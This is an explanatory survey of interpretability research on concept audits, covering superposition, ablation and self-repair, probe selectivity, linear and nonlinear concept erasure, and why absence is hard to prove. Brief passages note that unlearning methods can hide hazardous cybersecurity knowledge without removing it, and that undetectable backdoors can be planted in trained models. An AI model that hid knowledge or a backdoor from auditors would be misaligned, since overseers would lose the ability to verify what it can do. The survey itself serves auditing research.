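# Modular and sparse neural networks as a means of auditing which concepts a model has

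## Concepts, circuits and the structure of a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training sets these numbers using data, and nobody decides in advance what each one is for. A concept is a property of the input or of the world that the network may represent and use, such as "this text is Spanish". A concept audit is a test of whether a trained network has a given concept. Some researchers change how networks are trained in the hope of making their inner workings easier to identify, and so easier to audit. They allow few connections, keep connections short, divide the network into modules, or reserve a place in it for a chosen concept.

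Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model has the concept of Spanish. The auditor finds a component that responds to Spanish text, switches it off, and sees the model's Spanish get much worse. This may have removed the concept. But the component may have carried only part of it, another component may compensate for its loss, or the model may still have the knowledge but not show it on the auditor's tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give some evidence for the last possibility in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They examined models after "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget a topic, in this case hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge without removing it. The component may also have served several concepts, in which case switching it off damaged all of them.

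### Units, weights, features and circuits

A network consists of layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation on that input. A common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations vary with the input.

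Most current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. This list is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something back to it. Two sorts of component do the adding: attention heads, which mostly carry information from one token's position to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary units that work on one position at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the residual stream after layer L as a plain sum:

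h(L) = h(0) + the attention outputs of layers 1 to L + the MLP outputs of layers 1 to L

Here h(0) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before a component uses it. Everything else is added together, so a researcher can work out how much each component contributed to the total. Addition also lets a later component add to or cancel an earlier one's contribution.

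A layer's activations on one input form a vector in a space with one dimension for each unit. A feature is a pattern of activation, often a direction in this space, that stands for a concept. The feature for the concept "this text is Spanish", for example, is whatever inside the model corresponds to that property of the text. Barez and colleagues call a pattern a feature only if its activity predicts the concept and changing that activity changes the model's behaviour. They also warn that a model may represent a concept in more than one way. Researchers have found a direction in language models that increases or decreases refusal of requests, but this does not establish that the models represent refusal only in that way. An auditor who removes the direction may therefore leave other representations of refusal in place.

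No formal definition of a feature satisfies everyone. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) counts this among the field's most significant open questions, but adds that confused concepts can still be useful in practice.

A circuit is a set of units and connections inside a network that carries out one task. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If a text has contained "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" comes up again, the pair raises the probability of "Dalloway". An auditor needs to identify both the features that represent concepts and the circuits that use them, because a concept that a classifier can detect in a model's activations may have no effect on the model's output.

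### Switching a part off

Ablation means switching off a unit, a weight or a module by setting it to zero or to its average value over some set of inputs. It is attractive because it tests for causes. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a unit in an image classifier that detects dogs. If the unit does this reliably and no other unit does, the classifier should get worse at recognising dogs when the unit is off. The second condition is hard to meet. The paper also notes that the effect of disturbing a unit varies with the context and with which other units are disturbed at the same time.

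The effect of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the activation. If a unit's activation hovers around 5, setting it to 5 removes the variation and any information the unit carried about the input. Setting it to zero also removes a constant amount that later layers may depend on, so the model may get worse for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the two settings as different doses of the same intervention.

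Language models can also partly compensate when a component is ablated, or switched off, which is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues studied how language models recall facts and found that when they ablated one attention layer, another increased its effect and made up for part of the loss. Self-repair also happens among individual attention heads. Language models can complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and researchers have traced this to a circuit in which certain heads copy the right name into the prediction. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* recounts that when a researcher ablates those heads, a backup head becomes active and other heads, which normally work against the name, weaken. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several models, including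 GPT-2 Small and Llama-7B. They traced part of the repair to layer normalisation and part to a small set of neurons in the last layer. Many other neurons also shifted a little, which may point to further mechanisms.

A small drop in performance after an ablation has at least two possible explanations. The component may have done little, or something else may now do its job. McGrath and colleagues ask whether to attribute the output to the component that produces it in the intact model or to those that compensate when that component is removed. An auditor can show that a concept is present by finding either, but to claim that it is absent, the auditor has to account for both, and for any further backup that becomes active only after the first backup is removed.

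### Four kinds of structure

Researchers have changed the structure of the network itself to make such questions easier to settle. This work involves four kinds of structure, and writers sometimes use their names loosely.

A network is modular when its units form groups that are densely connected internally and weakly connected to each other. A designer can build in modularity by giving the network separate branches, which Räuker and colleagues call "hard" modularity. In "soft" modularity, units in different modules remain connected but have to compete for access to information. A module is an obvious candidate for removal as a whole. But because modularity is defined only by connections, a well-separated module may still hold only part of a concept, or many concepts.

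Locality is a restriction or penalty that makes units connect mainly to nearby units, so it requires the units to have a layout. Sharkey and colleagues describe a method that gives every unit a position in space and encourages connections between neighbours. Its name, brain-inspired modular training, reflects the hope that this will produce modules, but local connections don't guarantee them. If units in a long row each connect only to the few on either side, the connections are local, yet there is no natural place to divide the row. Modules can also exist without locality, since a group of densely connected units remains a group however far apart its members are.

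A network has weight sparsity when most of its weights are exactly zero, so most possible connections do not exist. Researchers achieve this by penalising nonzero weights during training or by pruning, which means deleting the weights that matter least. Räuker and colleagues report in their survey that pruning can sometimes shrink the number of weights by almost a factor of a hundred with little or no loss of performance. An auditor then has fewer connections to trace. If 1,000 units feed 1,000 others, there are a million possible weights, and keeping one in a hundred leaves each unit with about ten inputs to examine. But if those ten come from anywhere in the layer below, a single unit can depend on several hundred units three layers down, and the network has no modules. Sparse weights also do not guarantee clearer units. Räuker and colleagues cite a study of pruned image networks that found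 no increase in the interpretability of individual neurons.

Activation sparsity means that few units are active on any one input, though which units are active may change completely from one input to the next. One can estimate it by keeping only the strongest activations and seeing how much worse the model gets. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) cites such a test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many blocks of units, called experts. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by 2.9 percent. A mixture-of-experts model is usually not weight-sparse, because the weights inside each expert are mostly nonzero.

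The distinction matters for removal because an idle unit keeps all its weights and another input may activate it, whereas no input can use a connection whose weight is zero.

### Three features in two units

The main obstacle to this is that a concept often has no unit to itself. In a distributed representation, many units jointly encode a concept. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. The standard example is a unit in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A monosemantic unit responds to only one concept. In superposition, a network stores more features than its representation has dimensions by encoding them as overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also require that a single decoder, a rule for reading the features back, recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

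A small example, which Shi and colleagues use and which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed in trained networks, has three features and two units. Let feature 1 be "this text is Spanish", feature 2 "this text is about chess" and feature 3 "this text is a recipe". Each feature has a direction in the plane of the two units, 120 degrees from the others:

- feature 1 sets the two units to (1, 0)
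- feature 2 sets them to (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 sets them to (−0.5, −0.87)

If several features are present, each unit's activation is the sum of their numbers for that unit. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each of the two units' activations by the feature's number for that unit, adds the products and applies a ReLU.

A Spanish text that is neither about chess nor a recipe gives the two units the values (1, 0). The readout for feature 1 is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The readout for feature 2 is −0.5 × 1 + 0.87 × 0 = −0.5, and the readout for feature 3 is also −0.5. The ReLU turns 1, −0.5, −0.5 into 1, 0, 0, which is correct. The same holds for the other two features, so two units can carry three features without error when only one is present at a time.

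The arrangement is useful only if the features seldom occur together, because the readouts are wrong when they do. A Spanish text about chess puts the units at (0.5, 0.87), and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, or 0.5, 0.5 and 0 after the ReLU, so both features come through at half strength. A Spanish chess-themed recipe puts the units at (0, 0), the same values as for an English text about tax law. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can then tell whether all three features are present or none is.

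No arrangement of the directions avoids the overlap. Shi and colleagues show that for d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of different directions, come to at least d(d − m)/m. For three directions in two dimensions that is 1.5. In the example each of the six ordered pairs has an overlap of −0.5, whose square is 0.25, so the sum is exactly 1.5. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues space n features evenly round a circle, where the overlap between features i and j is proportional to cos(2π|i − j|/n). With five features, neighbours have a positive overlap of about 0.31, which a ReLU alone does not remove. The readout then needs a negative bias, a constant that lowers every value before the ReLU is applied, and larger weights to offset the bias's effect on the true signal.

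Suppose the auditor deletes a unit by setting it to zero. If the three features are equally common and occur one at a time, each unit's average is also zero, so setting the unit to its average would give the same result. The table gives the readouts for features 1, 2 and 3 after the ReLU.

| Feature present | Both units working | Unit 1 deleted | Unit 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Spanish) | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
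| 2 (chess) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 (recipe) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Deleting unit 1 removes Spanish. A Spanish text now produces (0, 0) on the two units, the same as a text with none of the features, so later layers cannot distinguish the two texts using these units. But the deletion also lowers chess and recipes to 0.75, which an auditor who checked only Spanish would miss.

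Deleting unit 2 leaves Spanish intact but makes chess and recipes indistinguishable, because either concept sets unit 1 to −0.5 and produces a reading of 0.25 for both. The model can still detect that one of them is present, but not which, so chess is neither removed nor intact. Deleting both units removes all three concepts, so no deletion of a unit here removes exactly one.

Instead of removing a unit, the auditor could remove the chess direction by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. This eliminates chess but reduces Spanish and recipes to 0.75, since the three directions overlap equally. Alternatively, the auditor could delete the two weights that carry chess into the units. Chess texts then no longer move the units, and the other features keep their full strength. This works because the example starts from a list of features with separate weights for each. An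 auditor of a trained language model doesn't have that list.

After unit 1 is deleted, chess and recipes share a single unit, which one pushes up and the other pushes down. Shi and colleagues work out this case for two independent features, each present with probability p. The best linear readout captures half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU captures 1 − p/(1 − p) of it, or about 99 percent when p is 0.01. A linear probe (a small classifier trained to read a concept from the activations) can therefore score low on a concept that the next layer can read almost perfectly.

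A network can have polysemantic units without superposition. Shi and colleagues start with two features at right angles, each on its own unit, and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each unit now responds to both features, so deleting either unit damages both. The directions are still at right angles, so an auditor who knows them can remove one feature without changing the other. In superposition, feature directions overlap, so removing one feature also removes part of others, even when the auditor knows its direction.

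### How far the example carries over

Training can produce superposition that nobody designed. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the networks gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the networks represented four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because most things a text can be about come up rarely, Elhage and colleagues suspect that superposition benefits large language models considerably, by letting them act like much larger networks.

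Whether large models work like this is still disputed. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary and mostly fixable design faults had produced the classic polysemantic units. A month later, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

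That is more encouraging for people who want to read a model than for people who want to delete something from it. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" when the question is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and also when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron's function is quite clear, but deleting it would affect two unrelated facts and probably remove neither completely. Deletion would therefore remain difficult even if superposition turns out to be rarer than researchers thought, because a fact can be spread over many neurons, some of which it shares with other facts.

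### The two questions

Elhage and colleagues described a complete list of a model's features as the ideal for an auditor, who could then begin to say that certain circuits do not exist in the model. If every feature had its own unit, a list of the units would also be a list of the features. They saw two main ways to get such a list, and thought the two could be combined. Researchers can look for features in an ordinary model after training, now usually with sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that re-describe activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary). Or they can train the model differently from the start, as with transformers in which most weights are zero.

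Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks by adding a penalty on activations, but the networks then performed their task less well. Sharkey and colleagues surveyed attempts on larger models up to early 2025 and found that in many efforts to train for interpretable activations, the models performed worse than ordinary ones and superposition returned in another way.

An auditor can ask whether this kind of structure makes circuits easier to find, and whether it can support a claim that the model lacks a concept. To answer the first question, the auditor can look for circuits in structured and unstructured networks and compare their size, the labour involved and how well they account for the model's behaviour. One good circuit does little to answer the second, because a claim of absence covers every unit, every direction and every backup that might become active once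 the obvious component is switched off. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present, and they list verifying absence among the tasks that call for looking inside the model.

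## What it takes to show that a concept is absent

An auditor can use a single good example to show that a model has a concept. If a model correctly answers questions about a Spanish newspaper article, and luck cannot explain the answers, it has the concept of Spanish in some form. To show that the model lacks the concept, an auditor would have to rule it out for every direction, every set of units and every input, which no single example can do.

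*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states this asymmetry formally. Suppose a probe reads a model's activations on two texts, one Spanish and one Portuguese. If the readings differ, the activations must differ too, so the model distinguishes the texts, but the model may also distinguish them when the readings are the same, because the probe may have discarded the difference. Identical readings show that the model treats the texts alike only if the probe preserves all the information in the activations. Most probes discard much of it, since they reduce thousands of numbers to one.

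### The size of the search

Switching off units one at a time is quick, but it can miss a concept that the model stores twice. Suppose two units both detect Spanish, and a later unit responds if either is active. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, and the model loses Spanish only when both are off. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* mentions this arrangement, an OR gate, as a known reason why searches that disturb activations miss components. To find the two units, the auditor has to test pairs, or triples if there are three copies.

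A layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs of units and 166,167,000 triples. At 1,000 tests a second, testing the pairs would take about eight minutes, the triples 46 hours, and sets of four about 16 months. The total number of possible sets is 2^1000, which has 302 digits. A module of 20 units has only 1,048,576 subsets, which would take under 18 minutes to test at the same rate. This is a large part of why small modules appeal to auditors, but it helps only if the auditor has some reason to ignore the units outside the module.

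Even a complete search over sets of units leaves out most directions, because just two units span a plane with infinitely many directions, and a concept can lie along any of them. Each of the million tests on a 20-unit module also covers only a tiny sample of the texts the model might receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different texts that are ten tokens long.

An auditor can also miss a concept by looking only for inputs that strongly activate a unit, as many methods do, because some units become less active when a concept is present. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied such units in image classifiers in *What is Missing?*. A unit of this kind needs only a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and a positive input from somewhere else. A classifier can recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of the snouts of other breeds.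 In a language model, a unit that is active on everything except Spanish would still encode the concept, but a list of the texts that activate it most would contain no Spanish.

### Five claims of absence

"The model lacks this concept" can mean at least five things. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Not shown: the concept does not appear in the model's outputs | The model may have the concept without expressing it, or may express it on inputs that nobody tried |
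| Not readable: no probe of a stated class can read the concept from the activations | A different class of probe may read it, and so may the model's own later layers |
| Not used: nothing the model does depends on the concept | The model may still carry the concept and begin to use it after further training |
| Not quickly relearned: brief fine-tuning does not bring the concept back | Other data or longer training may bring it back, and the model may be able to work it out from other things it knows |
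| Not derivable: the model can neither represent the concept nor work it out from what it does represent | Later training could still add it |

The order is only rough, because a claim further down does not always imply the ones above it. For example, a concept can be unused but still readable.

### No sign in the outputs

If a model shows a concept with probability p on each of n independent tests, the chance that it never shows the concept is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An auditor who never sees the concept in n tests can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. A thousand such tests put the rate below about 0.3 percent, and putting it below one in a million takes about three million. A model with a rate just under 0.3 percent would still show the concept nearly 3,000 times a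 day if people sent it a million such requests daily.

The bound holds only for the kind of input that the auditor sampled, so a thousand English prompts give no bound for Spanish ones. The tests must also be independent, and a thousand rewordings of one question may all fail for the same reason. Better tests cannot always make up for these limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant some kinds of behaviour in it that no efficient test can find.

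A model can also have knowledge that it almost never expresses. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse is or which company makes a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and measured knowledge by how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one. External scores came from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. The internal score came from a linear probe, trained on other questions, that read the model's activations as it processed a question and a proposed answer. Measured knowledge was on average 40 percent higher with the internal score than with the external scores, though the gap ranged from 14 percent for the Llama model to 57 percent for the Gemma model.

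Gekhman and colleagues found that in 9 percent of the questions, the right answer never came up in 1,000 samples, yet the internal score from their probe ranked it above every wrong answer once they added it to the list. The statistical bound is correct in these cases, since the model does produce the answer less than about 0.3 percent of the time, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. The probe may only measure whether a model can recognise an answer, which is easier than recalling it, but an auditor checking for hazardous knowledge would have reason to worry about either.

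Mahran points out that a model that cannot distinguish two inputs must give both the same answer, so if no answer is right for both, it must get at least one wrong. But a model that can distinguish them may also fail, for instance because it does not use the distinction on this task. To infer from a failure that the model cannot distinguish the inputs, the auditor must assume that the model uses every distinction it can make whenever the test requires it.

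### Whether the probe has learned the concept itself

Probes read the activations directly instead of the outputs. The auditor trains a probe on texts with known labels, such as Spanish and not Spanish, and then tests it on new texts. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant. Other probes are small neural networks with their own layer of units.

A probe that succeeds may have found the concept in the model, or it may have learned the concept from the labels, using activations that merely identify the words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to tell how much a probe can learn from the labels. Its probes predicted each word's part of speech, choosing from 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, each distinct word was given a random tag that it kept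 everywhere it occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
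| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it could also memorise nearly everything, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to discourage memorising, did not reliably improve selectivity. The choice of measure can also change conclusions about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may be higher on the first layer only because the probe can more easily identify the current word there.

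*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts to the model and found that it reached 74 percent accuracy on random tags, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. By the standard of control tasks, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activations cannot help with random labels. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) uses a different check, compressing the activations to fewer and fewer numbers before they reach the probe. A probe with few inputs has few weights for memorising labels,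 so if it stays accurate, the concept was probably in the activations.

Even a selective probe may detect something that only correlates with the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) deliberately built probes that relied on such spurious correlations, and these scored almost as well as ordinary ones. For example, a "Spanish" probe might detect inverted question marks. If an auditor removes whatever that probe reads and the probe then fails, the model may have lost only its representation of those marks and still have the concept of Spanish.

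### Why the class of probe matters

All these checks guard against finding a concept that isn't there. An auditor who wants to claim absence has to worry more about a probe too weak to detect a concept that is there. But the auditor can't just try stronger probes until one succeeds, because a strong enough probe nearly always will.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a standard transformer with smooth activation functions and random starting weights, two different prompts produce different activations at the last token with probability one. Training by gradient descent does not change this. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same activations. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the exact prompt from the activations at every position of one layer. Starting with the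 first token, it tries candidates from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed activations, then moves on to the next token.

One could therefore build a "probe" for Spanish that reconstructs the text from the activations and passes it to a separate language detector. It would work on any such model, even an untrained one. When the text itself determines a concept, the concept's absence has to mean that no probe in some stated class can read it from the activations, because the activations still contain the information. This is why the claim in the table specifies a class.

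The proof has exceptions that matter for structured networks. Two prompts can end up with the same internal representation if numbers are stored at low precision or if the network uses functions with sharp corners, such as ReLU, which turns both −1 and −2 into zero. The proof as it stands also does not cover networks whose designer forces most weights to be exactly zero, so these networks may actually lose information.

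Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a related problem with tests that change activations instead of just reading them. In these tests, a researcher proposes an algorithm, translates the model's activations into the algorithm's variables, and replaces one variable with its value from another input. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the researcher concludes that the model implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for choosing whether to complete a sentence with "Mary" or "John", even though the models could not do this task. Requiring the translation to be linear avoids this problem, but assumes that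 the model stores the variables linearly.

### When no linear probe can succeed

For linear probes there is an exact answer. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that these three conditions are equivalent:

- no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss
- the mean activation vector is the same for every class, for example for Spanish texts and for all other texts
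- every unit's activation has zero covariance with the label

A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. It is convex if the average of two predictions never has a higher loss than the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The constant guess is a probe that ignores the activations and always predicts the same probabilities.

The proof that equal means defeat every linear probe is short. Take any linear probe and replace its prediction on each text with its average prediction for that text's class. Because the loss is convex, this cannot increase the expected loss. Because the probe is linear, its average prediction for a class equals its prediction at the class's mean activation. If all the classes have the same mean, the probe now predicts the same thing everywhere, so it was never better than a constant guess. In the other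 direction, if the means differ, a probe that starts from the best constant guess can lower its cross-entropy by adding a small weight along the difference. The link with covariance follows from an identity, where Xᵢ is the activation of unit i and Zⱼ is 1 for texts in class j and 0 for others:

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(class j) × (mean of Xᵢ in class j − overall mean of Xᵢ)

The theorem also gives a way to erase a concept from activations. Belrose and colleagues first rescale the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. They then remove the directions that correlate with the label and undo the rescaling. Of all the edits that satisfy the theorem and consist of a linear map plus a constant, this one changes the activations least on average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that it removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept. The guarantee covers only the data on which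 the auditor computes the means. If that data consists of news articles, the means for different labels may still differ on poetry.

### A concept that linear probes miss

A simple example shows how much the theorem leaves out. Let x₁ be +1 if a model's answer is in Spanish and −1 if it is in English. Let x₂ be +1 if the user asked for Spanish and −1 if they asked for English. Suppose all four combinations are equally common, so x₁ and x₂ are independent, and the model has one unit for each variable. The concept "the answer is in the language the user asked for" equals the product x₁·x₂, which is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they don't.

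When the languages match, the two units hold (1, 1) or (−1, −1), with a mean of (0, 0). When they don't match, the units hold (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and the mean is again (0, 0). The means are equal, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess. For squared error one can check this directly. A probe that predicts b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has an expected squared error of

1 + b² + w₁² + w₂²

and the lowest value is 1, which the probe reaches by setting everything to zero and ignoring both units. Measured by this loss or any other convex one, every linear probe is at chance. Yet the concept is fully there, and multiplying the two activations recovers it without error.

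A network does not even need multiplication. Two ReLU units in the next layer are enough, because

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1 = x₁·x₂

for all four combinations. If the languages match, one of the ReLUs gives 2 and the other 0, so the total is 1. If they don't, both give 0 and the total is −1. An ordinary layer of a language model could compute this easily.

"At chance" here refers to the loss, and someone who picks a threshold by hand can do better on accuracy. The rule "the languages match only if both units are +1" is linear, and it is right for three of the four combinations, or 75 percent of the time. The theorem does not rule this out, because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives a similar warning about measures that rank examples by a probe's score. The paper also distinguishes between hiding a concept overall and within each group of examples. Among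 users who asked for Spanish, x₂ is always +1, so the product is x₁, which a linear probe can recover perfectly.

Researchers disagree about how often real models store concepts nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions nonlinear codes in small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a variable nonlinearly and demonstrably using it. Sutter and colleagues, writing a month earlier, saw strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

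There is less doubt that nonlinear probes can often recover a concept that an erasure method was supposed to remove. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) erased gender or race from the activations of BERT, an older language model, on three datasets of biographies and social media posts. They then trained several kinds of nonlinear probe and kept the best result. After the most successful earlier method, a probe still scored 8 to 12 percentage points above chance on the ordinary model and 12 to 14 on versions fine-tuned for the main task. After their own method, Obliviator, the probes scored roughly at chance.

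*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called the problem largely open, but *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) now offers a partial theory. Its method trains a network to compress activations into a code that is independent of the concept, and to rebuild the activations from that code and the concept's label. If the independence is exact and the rebuilding is perfect, no probe of any kind can read the concept from the code, and the code keeps all the other information in the activations. Training on a finite sample may not meet either condition.

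The theory also assumes that the concept is independent of everything the researcher wants to keep. Entangled concepts violate this assumption. Suppose a researcher wants to erase gender from biographies but keep profession. Some professions have many more women than others, so knowing that someone is a nurse gives some information about gender. An eraser therefore has to leave in some information about gender or remove some information about profession. Simai and colleagues found in simulations that slight dependence does only slight damage.

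### Nothing depends on the concept

How well a probe can read a concept may differ from how much the network uses it. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from single layers of BERT and found that its predictions suffered most when they did so in layer 11, whereas previous work had found that linear probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, an undated project, removed one direction for a visual concept, such as the shape of a figure, from a network that sorted images by layout, shape and stroke. The probe's accuracy fell, but the network still sorted the images correctly, so removing that direction had not removed the information the network used.

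To show that a model does use a concept, a researcher needs to control for the general damage that erasure causes. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models and, for comparison, erased the same number of randomly chosen directions. The random erasure left LLaMA 7B's prediction error at 0.69 bits per byte of text, while erasing parts of speech raised it to 1.73. An older, cruder erasure method raised it to 3.24, so a researcher who used only that method would have overestimated how much the model relied on parts of speech.

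A null result is harder to interpret. In the example of the matching languages, the covariance between each unit and the concept is already zero, so this kind of eraser would change nothing. An auditor might conclude that the model does not use the concept, even though two ReLU units in the next layer compute it on every input. With ablations, the problem is self-repair, which *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found across the whole range of text used in pretraining. The repair is only partial, so a sensitive enough test should still detect some loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* also describes a method for finding backups by removing the main components and then checking which others have become more important.

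### What missing connections prove

The structure of a network can show, without any search, that the output does not depend on a particular module. In a graph of the network, an arrow runs from one unit to another wherever the weight between them is not zero. Each unit's value depends only on the input and the units with arrows pointing to it, so if no path of arrows leads from a module to the output, the output cannot depend on that module.

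The proof uses the set made up of the output and every unit with a path to it. If a unit is in this set, so are all the units that feed it, because they reach the output through it. The output can therefore be computed from the input using only this set. The module has no units in the set, so setting its units to any values leaves the output unchanged. This holds for every input, every subset of the module's units and every direction in its activations. A computer can check that the module has no path to the output without running the network, by following the arrows backwards from the output and visiting each nonzero weight once.

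The architecture of an ordinary language model can show that some information is absent. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so we know without a probe or an ablation that the activations at the fifth word do not depend on the sixth. The model may still predict the sixth word from the earlier ones.

For the argument to work, the graph has to include every route by which one value can affect another:

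- A small weight is still a connection. A weight of 0.001 matters if the activation is 1,000.
- In a transformer, whatever a module adds to the residual stream can travel straight to the output. Through layer normalisation, a change to one number in the stream can also alter all the others.
- Attention and routing let some activations decide how much others count, which is an influence even where no ordinary weight joins the two.
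- When a model writes text, its output becomes part of its next input.

The argument also works in only one direction, because the output may not depend on the module even when there is a path between them. Two routes can cancel out, or a ReLU along the way may never become active.

More importantly, proving that the output does not depend on a module does not prove that the network lacks the concept. Suppose an auditor identifies a module that detects Spanish and sets all its outgoing weights to zero. The output then provably does not depend on the module, because no path connects them. But one can do this to any module in any network, and the rest of the network still receives the same text. It may contain another Spanish detector, or a backup that was inactive until the module was cut off. It may also have units for x₁ and x₂ and compute their product. The auditor labeled the module "Spanish"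 on the basis of experiments, and the graph cannot show that the concept exists only there.

The graph can reduce the remaining work. If only 20 units have a path to the output that interests the auditor, the auditor can ignore the other units and test all 1.05 million subsets of those 20. If 1,000 units have a path, even testing every set of four is impractical.

### Relearning and derivation

A concept that a model doesn't use may still be easy to bring back. A relearning test measures how quickly the model recovers the concept when someone fine-tunes it on the topic. The natural comparison is a similar model that never learned the concept, because a capable model may learn almost anything quickly. Slow recovery is evidence against hidden knowledge, but only for the data and training methods the auditor tried.

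The claim that a model can neither represent a concept nor derive it is much harder to support. One way would be to show that inputs which differ in the concept produce identical activations, because the later layers would then have to produce the same output for them. Nikolaou and colleagues' result rules this out for standard transformers when the text determines the concept. The auditor would instead have to show that the model cannot compute the concept from the information it has. Belrose and colleagues suspect that this is intractable in the worst case, since activations could hold a concept in encrypted form.

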